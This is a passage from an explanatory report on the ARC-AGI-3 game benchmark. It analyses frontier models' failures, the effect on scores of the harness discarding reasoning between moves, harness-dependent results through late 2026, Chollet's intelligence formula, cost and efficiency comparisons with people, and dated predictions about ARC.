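In other cases, a model won a level with a wrong theory of the game. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the assumption that a click teleported its character. The game requires pushing objects and matching shapes, but the first level could be won despite the mistake. On level 2, Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered.

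The scores for single games show that completing a level is weak evidence of understanding. Opus scored 2.04% on ka59, which has seven levels, so the baseline for the first level must have been about 28 actions. Opus took only about a third more actions than that, even though its theory of the game was wrong. In ar25, it correctly recognized on its fourth move that the game mirrored its movements, and it also completed the first level. But its score was less than a tenth of its ka59 score. It scored 0.15%, which implies that it used more than four times the baseline number of actions.

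The two models tended to fail differently. Opus settled on a theory quickly and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but didn't commit to them. In ar25 it also noticed the mirroring, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The study's examples are useful, but it gives no counts, so it can't show how often each failure occurred. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning under the standard test, so ARC Prize used runs in a special mode that asked for more explanation. The model may have played differently in that mode. The study also didn't cover what people were thinking as they played. Some may also have thought of Breakout when they first saw ls20, then dropped the idea after a move or two.

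### What skeptics concluded that spring

In its launch announcement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize wrote: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The Decoder objected that the two figures use different scales. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, whereas the AI figure measures efficiency, so the comparison exaggerated a real gap.

Chollet argued that general intelligence means being able to face any new task without special preparation. Since ordinary people could solve these games without instructions, a general AI shouldn't need a strategy written by hand. The paper also concluded that language models "remain bound to task-specific training", while it described human reasoning as not bound by domain knowledge.

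That contrast is overstated, because people bring core knowledge to the games. The paper's narrower point, that reasoning models need a way to check their answers, is more convincing. In the still puzzles, they can check against the demonstrations. In a game, the player gets confirmation of being on the right track only when a level ends, and even that can mislead, as it did in ka59.

The Decoder expected the replay study to encourage critics who see language models as pattern matchers without real understanding. Mistaking ls20 for Breakout fits the coverage claim, since the model treated a new game as one from its training data. The launch scores also fit the claim, but they are weaker evidence than they look. ARC-AGI-3 changed the format and scoring of ARC-AGI-2 and also required exploration, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to novelty alone. The scores aren't evidence for or against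 the architecture claim, because the launch table included no other kind of system.

momom2 drew the opposite conclusion from the same paper, expecting the benchmark to become "pretty trivial" once models learned to build their own harnesses. Later in 2026, systems did beat it under some test conditions.

Some of the failures in the replays don't fit the coverage claim well. GPT-5.5 named the mirroring in ar25, so it had the concept of reflection. On the second level of that game, Opus discovered that the mirror axis could move, but then inferred other rules that didn't exist. Both models had the right idea but failed to stick to it, and more training on similar games might not fix that.

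## Memory between moves and the ARC-AGI-3 scores of late 2026

A model that keeps dropping good ideas may be bad at reasoning, or the test software may be deleting its ideas. In July 2026 OpenAI found that ARC Prize's software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move of an ARC-AGI-3 game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored a then-record 7.8% on the semi-private games. In September OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning.

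### What the software discarded

A language model retains nothing between requests, so on each turn the harness has to send it everything it will know about the game so far. A reasoning model writes private reasoning before each visible reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness kept the visible replies, which held the chosen action and perhaps a short note, but discarded the reasoning. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

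In the game ls20, for instance, a model might press up and reason privately that the square it controls moved five cells, that the yellow bar probably shows the moves left, and that a symbol across the board is worth visiting. If its visible reply is only "up", it gets the grids and the word "up" on the next turn and has to work out the rest again, possibly reaching a different conclusion.

The 175,000-character limit was also tight. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the limit allowed at most about 42 grids. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, level 6 of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions. A model would lose the record of that level's opening before finishing it, and would already have lost the record of the five earlier levels, where it learned the rules.

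OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One returns the model's private reasoning to it on every turn. The other, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the oldest part. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote only a sixth as many tokens, so the gain did not come from more thinking. OpenAI reports scores only for both settings together, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

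The company tested its own model, on games that anyone can study. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the Opus 5 score seems to come from the hidden games, since The Decoder says it quadrupled the record. If the two settings had helped Sol by the same proportion on the hidden games, it would have scored about 22%, still below Opus 5.

### Writing a game's rules as a program

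Other developers had the model turn what it learned into a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that works roughly as follows:

1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
3. The harness tests the program against the moves made so far, and the model corrects any mismatch.
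4. The model uses the program to plan a sequence of moves, and plays it in the real game.
5. If the game does something unexpected, the model revises the program and the plan.

After one move in ls20, an invented first version of the program might be:

```
def predict(row, column, moves_left, action):
    if action == "up":
        row = row - 5
    return row, column, moves_left - 1
```

If the agent later presses "up" beside a wall and the square stays where it is, the prediction fails. The model then adds a condition for walls and reruns the program on every earlier move to check that it still reproduces the results. Once the program is reliable, the agent can try thousands of moves inside it without lowering its score.

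This is the refinement loop from ARC-AGI-2, with recorded moves in place of demonstrations. The model also gets a check on every move, instead of only at the end of each level, because it can compare the predicted grid with the real one. The check covers how the game works but not what counts as winning, so an agent could predict the result of every move perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal.

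The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the setup mattered, and why it is important to know where each number comes from:

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Games | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Semi-private | 7.8% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| Official harness | Public | 13.3% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| Reasoning retained, history compacted | Public | 38.3% | Reported by OpenAI |
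| Schema | Public | 95.35% | Reported by Schema's developers |

Schema reached 98.98% on the public games with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. For both Schema scores, when a game scored below 80, the developers ran it again with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the higher score. If an agent solves a hard game on half of its attempts, keeping the better of two attempts raises its success rate on that game to 75%. The developers applied this rule to every game, but a player meeting a game for the first time gets no rerun. The scores still show that Sol, with its weights unchanged, could play the public games far better than its 13.3% score suggested.

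Later harnesses were simpler. Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents*, present a general framework in which the agent is a Python object. The model acts by writing Python and stores what it needs to remember in the object's fields. The framework can summarize a long history while keeping the full record searchable. For ARC-AGI-3, they replaced several agents that jointly modeled the game with a single agent and one page of instructions, and report a better trade-off between score and cost.

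PRO-LONG, another harness, writes everything that happens to a log outside the model's context, and the model uses code to find the parts it needs. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, used this approach in a system that its developers say scored 99.95%, another vendor-reported result. They report in their post that PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and a similar harness, WorldModeler, at comparable scores. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's first place for papers in 2026 with a method that also lets a model search its complete history with code.

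When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what the game did, a step that Schema's designers had built into their harness.

### Standard and Provider Adapter

On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published Astra's results on the semi-private games under two conditions. In both, the model plays through a general interface and gets no advice about the games.

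Under the Standard harness, a model's private reasoning is lost on the next turn, except for what it chooses to write down where the harness can read it. The March prompt contained an implicit warning about this, a statement that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn.

The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the developer built for its model. For Astra, these features keep its private reasoning available from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and shorten long conversations through compaction. OpenAI had turned on the same two features for Sol in July.

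| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. When both conditions use the same setting, the gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. So with the Standard harness, more reasoning on each move made up for some of the lost memory, while with the Adapter it made little difference. In the games that Astra solved under both conditions, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

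ARC Prize could read Astra's visible notes, which were unusually compact. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One entry in the game wa30 recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. Another note listed, in order, which mechanisms to extend and which to shorten. The symbols in these notes stand for changing quantities, much like the variables that Marcus doubted networks would reliably acquire, and Astra produced them without an added symbolic component.

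### Astra with its reasoning set to "none"

Since o3, the usual explanation for progress on ARC had been long reasoning, which plain models lacked. Astra's score of 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" seems to contradict this. When Astra kept its memory, higher reasoning settings added at most about three points.

But Astra with this setting is still not a plain model, because it has had reasoning training. It can write out its steps in the visible reply, and it had many turns to do so. The run also cost more than the one at maximum effort ($23,457 compared with $17,332). The price covers the text Astra read as well as the text it wrote, so it doesn't measure thinking directly, but it is too high for Astra to have beaten the games with very little computation.

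In the Standard column, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with low effort. One possible reason is that, with private reasoning off, Astra wrote more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. At low effort, it would have done some of that thinking in private, and the harness deleted private reasoning. ARC Prize gives no explanation, so this is a guess.

In a static puzzle, a model's chain of reasoning is also its memory. The model can look back at everything it has written until it answers, so nobody could separate the benefit of thinking longer from the benefit of remembering those thoughts. The games separate the two because the Standard harness breaks the chain after every move. Astra's scores suggest that what matters is letting conclusions build up over the whole game, and that long private thinking before each move is only one way to do this. This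 supports a weaker version of the view that long reasoning was the missing part. A stricter test would give the Adapter's memory to a base model without reasoning training.

### Scores at the end of 2026

The newer models' results, from Faisal's December report and ARC Prize's list of November 20, show the same gap:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
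| Gemini 4 Carbon | not given | 99.1% (probably) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize lists one score per model without naming the harness. The listed scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their Adapter scores, so the scores for Carbon and Fable 5.2 probably come from the Adapter too.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 is slightly ahead with the Adapter. Fable 5.2's score seems to drop much less than the other models' scores when it has to rely on notes, perhaps because it writes better notes.

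Most smaller models still score poorly on these games. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.6%. Inkling 2 Small solves 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so skill at static puzzles does not guarantee skill at games. Some of these models may have run without an adapter, and if so, poor memory could explain part of their low scores.

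Tufa Labs won the year's offline contest on the private games with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

Faisal doesn't describe Tufa Labs' final system, but ARC Prize described the one that led the contest at the end of June, called The Duck. It used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which played by writing and running Python. The model could view the board as an image, as text, or through a tool that zoomed in on regions. In long games, The Duck dropped the oldest messages, as the official harness had done. Its developers found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance, and credited their gains to image input and better base models.

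In the next two entries, a model looked at pictures of the board, chose moves directly, and kept a written memory of what it had learned. The third-placed entry, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, included software for generating several candidate moves and picking among them, but its best run had this software switched off. Murad also found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones, which is a good reason to be careful with the near-perfect public scores of Schema and similar harnesses.

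Tufa Labs' 72.56% is higher than GPT-6.2's Standard score, but the two are hard to compare. They come from different hidden games, and Tufa Labs had months to design its system for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize wanted to keep that kind of preparation off its official leaderboard.

### Which score counts?

ARC Prize refused harnesses in March, saying it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not the designer's. A person who knows what ARC-AGI-3 games are like can write strategies into a harness that raise the score without making the model better at anything else. ARC Prize set up a separate community leaderboard for results with harnesses. It does not verify these results and warns against reading them as progress toward general intelligence.

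Its main evidence was an experiment in which ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then ran the harnesses on the full public set. With one of them, the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. ARC Prize concluded that a harness's gains on games its designers have seen do not carry over to games they haven't seen.

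The example doesn't support that conclusion very well. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked with, so the harness apparently carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another, which makes it unreliable but not useless outside the games it was built on. ARC Prize also concluded, with better support, that the models could read the grids, use the controls, and win with the right strategy.

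momom2 compared the refusal to banning chain of thought. ARC Prize's own paper makes the comparison awkward, because it describes chain of thought as something that began as an outside harness around GPT-3 and that OpenAI later built into o1. It predicted that good harness ideas would keep moving into the models in this way. It also allowed models to use any tools their developers ran behind the interface, since it couldn't see them. So the original rule partly depended on where a piece of software ran, and a company could have passed the test by moving its memory features to its own servers.

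Chollet drew a better distinction, between harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 and general-purpose settings. About a day after the launch, Symbolica published results from its own harness. In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the user lairv relayed the developers' statement that the harness was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts. But when OpenAI published its July results, The Decoder reports, he accepted settings that had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to all customers. He saw "a potential parity issue" if each company used different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

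ARC Prize now reports results with both the Standard harness and the Adapter. It still believes that a future general AI should be able to beat the games with the Standard harness, which also gives every company's model the same interface. The Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. OpenAI makes the stronger argument for the Adapter, which is that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so removing it tests them in a situation they were never trained for.

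Critics discounted the high score because of this gap, as in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). But the Adapter contains no strategy or knowledge of the games. It stores and shortens what Astra itself worked out. Sol had much the same two features in July and scored 38.3% on the easier public games, whereas Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ones. OpenAI's best score with the Standard harness also rose, from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. The memory features were necessary for the top score, but the newer model made a very large difference under either condition.

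The Standard score is the cleaner measure for comparing companies' models, although it partly tests how well a model takes notes. The Adapter score is more relevant to the skeptics' claims, because those claims are about what networks can learn, and the people who set the human baseline could remember their thinking from the previous move. PRO-LONG is a different case because it gave Astra a place to run code, while ARC Prize's human players had neither that nor a scratch pad.

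### The spring scores in hindsight

Some of the failures in the spring replays now look like effects of the test, though skeptics had read the scores below 1% as a failure of reasoning. GPT-5.5 kept moving from one theory to another, as one would expect if it lost its reasoning after every move. OpenAI says ARC Prize's analysis of those replays prompted it to look more closely.

Lost memory doesn't fully explain the low scores. In ka59, Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem and held on to a wrong theory for too long. Retaining reasoning roughly tripled Sol's public score, but the same gain would have raised GPT-5.5's score only from 0.43% to about 1.3%. A weaker model might have gained less or more than Sol, and running GPT-5.5 again with its reasoning kept would test this directly. But the evidence suggests that the spring models were bad at these games even allowing for the harness.

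The low scores were therefore fair evidence of how those models played a new game with little help, but poor evidence of a limit on deep learning. There was reason to doubt such a limit at the time, because the paper that reported the scores also reported that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in TR87. GPT-4o's low scores on ARC-AGI-1 had been misleading in a similar way.

Astra's result is also stronger evidence against the coverage claim than the high scores on static puzzles were, because ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. A skeptic can still point out that more than five months passed between the launch and Astra's test. That was long enough for a developer to generate and train on many games of its own, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did. But such training would have had to cover mechanics absent from the 25 public games, which is much harder than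 making variations of a published puzzle.

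## Efficiency compared with people

A system can match people's scores and still need far more experience or computation, so high ARC scores alone don't refute the efficiency claim. Chollet tried to express that difference as a formula in his 2019 definition of intelligence.

### A formula for intelligence

The formula gives a system credit for the skills it acquires and divides the credit by the help it had:

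```
I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]
```

Here w is the importance of a task and θ is the skill level that counts as solving it. C is one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, p(C) is its probability, and Σ sums over all such courses. A system that reaches the level half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

The other three terms measure information. H(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as input. "Solution" means the shortest program that solves the task.

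- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that is still missing when one already has the starting system and the simplest program that fits the training examples: H(solution | starting system, simplest fit) / H(solution). If the simplest fit already solves the test, GD is zero.
- Priors (P) are the share of the solution that the system contains before training: 1 − H(solution | starting system) / H(solution).
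- Experience (E) is the relevant new information that each training step offers, added up over all steps and divided by H(solution). If the system fails to absorb something, the same information counts again the next time.

Suppose the shortest program for the falling puzzle is 100 bits long, and two systems both start with 40 of those bits as knowledge about objects. The demonstrations contain another 40. The last 20 cover situations that neither the starting knowledge nor the demonstrations settle, so a system has to get them right on its own. One system learns all 40 bits from the demonstrations in a single pass. The other learns 10 bits per pass, so it needs four passes. These contain 40, 30, 20 and 10 bits that it hasn't yet learned, or 100 in total.

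| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Priors | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Intelligence on this puzzle (w = θ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Both systems solve the puzzle, so they would tie on a leaderboard, but the fast learner's rating under the formula is 75% higher. A third system, whose builder had programmed in a routine for falling cells, would also solve the puzzle, but its rating would be zero because it would have nothing left to generalize.

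Nobody has computed Chollet's formula for a real model, mainly because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Compression software gives only an upper limit on that program's length, and the formula subtracts one such length from another, so the error could easily be larger than the result. Calculating P, the term for prior knowledge, would require working out how much a network with billions of weights already contains about a hidden puzzle. Someone would also have to choose the tasks and decide how important each one is, which Chollet regarded as subjective.

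For practical use, Chollet recommended a simpler comparison of two systems with similar priors, to see which needs less experience to reach the same skill on the same tasks. His formula leaves out computation, time and energy, which he mentioned as other kinds of efficiency that someone might want to measure.

### What people score

The comparison also needs a human score, and published scores range from about 42% to 100%, depending on who took the test and what counts as success.

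| Test | People | Individual results | Group result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private | 2 testers | 97% and 98% | 100% between them |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 946 online workers | 64.2% on average | At least one person solved 98.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 in person | About 60% on average | At least two people solved each puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | About 500 in person | Players finished 42% of their public games | At least two people finished each game |

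The two testers' scores are a poor estimate of typical human performance. Chollet and colleagues say that people at the higher end of the intelligence range can score above 97%.

To better estimate human performance, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, recruited 1,729 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. After solving a tutorial puzzle, most received five random puzzles from either the public training set or the public evaluation set. They had three attempts at each puzzle and were told after each attempt whether it was right. They averaged 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles. With two attempts, the limit for machines, the evaluation average was 60.2%.

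A quarter of the workers on the evaluation puzzles dropped out before the end. The three-attempt average would have been 55.9% if they had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. About a third of the workers solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. LeGris and colleagues warn that such averages describe what online workers do at a given rate of pay, which may differ from what people can do.

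ARC Prize's figure of about 30 seconds per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle is probably too low for a typical person. The workers took over four minutes per attempt on the training puzzles and over six and a half on the evaluation puzzles. They spent much of that time drawing the answer, but their estimated thinking time on puzzles they solved was still between one and two minutes.

For ARC-AGI-2, people worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. ARC Prize (2025) puts their average at 60%. Chollet and colleagues also give averages of 66% over attempts and 75% over puzzles.

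The 100% that ARC Prize reports for people on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 is compatible with these averages. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two of them succeed is 99.8%, so a group can meet this two-person threshold on every puzzle even though its typical member fails four in ten. With ten testers, a puzzle that only one person in five can solve would still meet the threshold about 62% of the time. Vahdati and colleagues write that humans maintain near-perfect accuracy across all three versions, but that is true only of groups and a few strong individuals.

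ARC-AGI-3 shows the difference most clearly, because ARC Prize Foundation published the results for each public game. All ten players who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. Over the 25 games, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The rate for the hidden games could be higher or lower. *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as harder than the public games for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder.

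These averages may understate what people can do. Participants in both in-person studies had 90 minutes and received a fixed fee plus $5 for each success, so they could earn more by giving up on a hard item and trying an easier one. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of some ARC-AGI-3 players who had skipped through games with little effort.

### Moves

ARC Prize compared GPT-6 Astra with people by the number of actions each needed to finish a level. Action count is the ARC Prize measure closest to what Chollet means by experience, because each action can teach the player something about the game. With the Provider Adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could finish.

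The baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, so Astra's advantage over an ordinary player is probably larger than these figures suggest. But people had little reason to save actions. They earned money by finishing games before the session ended, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out. Astra had no such deadline, and its reasoning didn't count as actions. A fairer test would pay people for each action they saved.

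ARC Prize gives no corresponding figures for the Standard harness, but Astra's score of 62.7% there is too low for it to have matched the baseline on nearly every level. So the evidence refutes the version of the efficiency claim about experience with the new task when Astra keeps its memory, but not when it doesn't.

### Money

The run that beat the human baseline cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set. The Standard run at the same effort cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, and scored much lower. ARC Prize lists these costs beside the semi-private scores but doesn't state that they cover only those 55 games. If they also covered the 25 public games, the costs per game would be about $217 and $326. Both runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

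People received $115 for a session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. But more than half of those attempts failed, at least on the public games, while Astra finished nearly everything. The comparison changes a good deal if one counts finished games, or the ten players whom ARC Prize needed to show that people can solve a game:

| What the money buys | People | Astra, Provider Adapter | Ratio |
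|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at a game | $12.78 | $315 | 25 |
| One finished game | About $35 | About $315 | 9 |
| Ten people's attempts at a game | About $149 | $315 | 2 |

The second and third rows include the $5 bonuses and assume that people finish 42% of games, as they did on the public set. People cost less in every row, so the efficiency claim holds for these games if one measures computation by its price.

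People no longer have a cost advantage over models on the static puzzles. ARC Prize put the human cost of an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at $17, but guessed that people would do the work for $2 to $5. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% on those puzzles, about the same as the average person, at $0.04 each, a fiftieth of the lowest human estimate. As recently as February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues had put the most efficient leading models at 20 to 40 times the cost of human effort. Prices on ARC-AGI-1 fell even further after o3.

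The $17 figure has a problem similar to the one in the table, because ARC Prize listed it beside both the average person's 60% and the group's 100%. The study's fees and number of correct answers imply a cost of $12 to $14 per correct answer, so $17 is roughly the cost of one person's success, and a group of up to ten costs more.

Prices are a rough measure of computation. ARC Prize uses the retail price of tokens, which may be above or below the cost of providing them, and a participant's fee mostly pays for their time. ARC Prize therefore also estimated the energy that a player's brain uses. At 20 watts and ordinary electricity prices, it costs 0.067 cents per game. This should be compared with the cost of the electricity that Astra's servers used, which ARC Prize doesn't give. Astra's $315 is almost half a million times as much, but it is the full retail price of a commercial service.

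### Experience before the test

Measuring efficiency in actions or dollars leaves out what a player learned beforehand. Where the amounts are known, people needed much less practice on ARC itself than AI systems did. The online workers solved one tutorial puzzle, while NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, trained on more than 100,000 artificial ones. Small networks that trained from scratch on one puzzle at a time had no prior practice, but they scored well below the human average.

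General experience is harder to compare. Large language models are trained on trillions of words. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would read about 7 billion in 80 years, less than a hundredth as many. But Chollet's formula counts only information relevant to the task, and court rulings and recipes contain almost none that helps with the falling puzzle. A toddler who has spent two years dropping and stacking things may have more relevant experience than the model.

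The formula's result also depends on when training starts. If pretraining is part of the starting system, it counts as priors, whose value can't exceed 1, although it may also reduce the generalization difficulty. If pretraining counts as experience, its value has no upper limit and could be very large for a slow learner. Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, which would rule out every language model on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

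People also start with prior knowledge, from evolution and from childhood. Chollet argued that genes can store only a little information, about things that stay true for a very long time. In his view, evolution gave people core knowledge, which ARC allows every system to have. Chollet and colleagues also note that children acquire these concepts early, which suggests that later learning matters little.

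The ARC-AGI-2 study offers some support for this. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's results and their occupation or their experience with programming, math or puzzles, so specialized practice seems to matter little. But everyone in the study had the ordinary experience of growing up, and the results can't show how much that helped.

A defender of deep learning can object that evolution gave people ways of learning as well as facts. Chollet left learning strategies out of the priors because he considered them part of intelligence itself. By the same reasoning, what pretraining teaches about the puzzles should count against a model, but what it teaches about how to learn should not. Pretraining would then be partly equivalent to evolution.

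It seems right not to count general pretraining against a system, but practice aimed at the test should still count. Companies keep their training data secret, which makes that practice impossible to measure, so the efficiency claim remains untested in this sense for the leading models.

The test also suited human abilities. People are unusually good at problems laid out on a flat surface, though even there their skill is narrow. Chollet's paper cites experiments in which people found nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but did worse than a very simple rule when asked to find the longest. ARC Prize's designers chose grids and dropped or revised any game that fewer than two people could finish. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline even on these games, which makes its lead harder to dismiss.

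## Dated predictions and the replacement of beaten tests

Within six months of launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize acknowledged that it had been wrong to expect AI to keep needing more actions than people. Most claims about ARC are harder to check because they have no date or number.

Many of the checkable predictions date from June 2024. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both founders in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* on June 11, the day they launched their million-dollar contest. Six days later, Greenblatt gave probabilities for several forecasts in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. On Manifold, people betting play money set odds on the contest's grand prize in *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* and *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*. Chollet and colleagues added ARC Prize's own expectations in January 2026.

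| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2020 | Systems without structured internal models "will forever resemble GPT-2" | Language models beat ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Can't be scored: the models may have learned such structures |
| Chollet, June 2024 | "Pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% in a year | o3 scored 87.5% six months later | Wrong, if an unreleased model counts |
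| Knoop, June 2024 | On 85% in the contest: "We don't expect that to happen this year" | The best 2024 entry scored 55.5% | Right |
| Knoop, June 2024 | ARC "is going to take years to solve" | o3 passed 85% in six months, outside the contest's limits | Wrong without those limits |
| Chollet, June 2024 | Contest winners will merge deep learning with discrete program search | The top entries of 2024 and 2025 trained networks at test time | Wrong for those years, unclear for 2026 |
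| Patel's optimistic friends, June 2024 | Training on successful reasoning will arrive "within the next couple of years" | OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 | Right |
| Greenblatt, June 2024 | 80%: the next generation of models will "substantially advance performance" | GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% | Right |
| Greenblatt, June 2024 | ARC "just gets solved by scale", with suitable tools and prompting | Models with reasoning training solved it | Right about the result, partly right about the cause |
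| Manifold, late 2024 | 54%: someone claims the grand prize by the end of 2025 | Nobody did | Slightly worse than a coin flip |
| Manifold, June 2026 | 45%: someone claims it before January 2027 | Yi-Chia Chen won it in December 2026 | Slightly worse than a coin flip |
| Chollet and colleagues, January 2026 | The accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-2 is "primarily bottlenecked by engineering" | The top contest score rose from 24% to 91.25% | Probably right |
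| Chollet and colleagues, January 2026 | The efficiency gap needs "fundamental science and new ideas" | The 91.25% entry met the contest's computing limits | Probably wrong |
| Chollet and colleagues, January 2026 | Machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" remain science fiction | AI proved famous open conjectures that year | Can't be scored: the term has no threshold |
| ARC Prize, before March 2026 | AI will need more actions than people | Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels | Wrong |

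### Who saw reasoning models coming

Chollet attached a condition to his forecast about the 80% score. If a model did score that high, he said, one would have to ask how, because training on "millions or billions of puzzles similar to ARC" would still be memorization. This condition doesn't excuse the forecast, because the only ARC training that OpenAI disclosed for o3 was on about 300 public puzzles. A better defense is that OpenAI never sold the high-scoring version. The o3 it did sell had reached only 60.8% by June 2025, when the year covered by the forecast ended.

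The most precise forecast in the interview came from Patel's friends, who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a couple of years but agreed with Chollet that larger models alone would not be enough. They thought models also needed reinforcement learning that encouraged them to continue lines of reasoning that led to correct answers, and that this would be fairly straightforward to add. Chollet disagreed, calling it "the very hard and unobvious part."

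OpenAI released o1-preview three months later, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero used nearly the same recipe Patel had described. The friends were right about both the timing and the method. Patel doesn't name them, so we can't tell whether any of them worked at an AI company and already knew what was coming.

Chollet also called language models "an off-ramp on the path to AGI" because they drew money and researchers away from other ideas. This was wrong as a forecast about ARC, since language models with reasoning training later beat ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Whether it was also wrong about AGI depends on what these models still lack.

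ARC Prize came closer to predicting o3's score in September 2024, when its *OpenAI o1 Results* stated that accuracy would keep rising with the logarithm of computation as long as the system had an outside check on its answers. By that rule, enough computation could produce a high score. Yet Chollet called o3's score "surprising" in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). Two days before that score came out, the best result in ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) was 53.6%.

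### Greenblatt's conditions

Greenblatt gave five probabilities, but four of them depended on experiments that nobody is known to have run. If three top engineers had a year, $10 million of computation and permission to train GPT-4o further, Greenblatt gave them a 70% chance of beating typical online workers on the public evaluation set for under $100 per puzzle, and a 35% chance of reaching 85%. The other two probabilities were for Greenblatt's own program-writing method, which Greenblatt gave a 60% chance of beating the online workers and a 30% chance of reaching 85% if the next generation of models had much better vision.

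The closest real case to the first pair is o3, which scored 82.8% on that set with six samples per puzzle. ARC Prize's cost estimates range from $20 to $200 per puzzle, so some fall below Greenblatt's limit and others above it. The forecast was also about what people could get out of GPT-4o, which o3's success doesn't settle.

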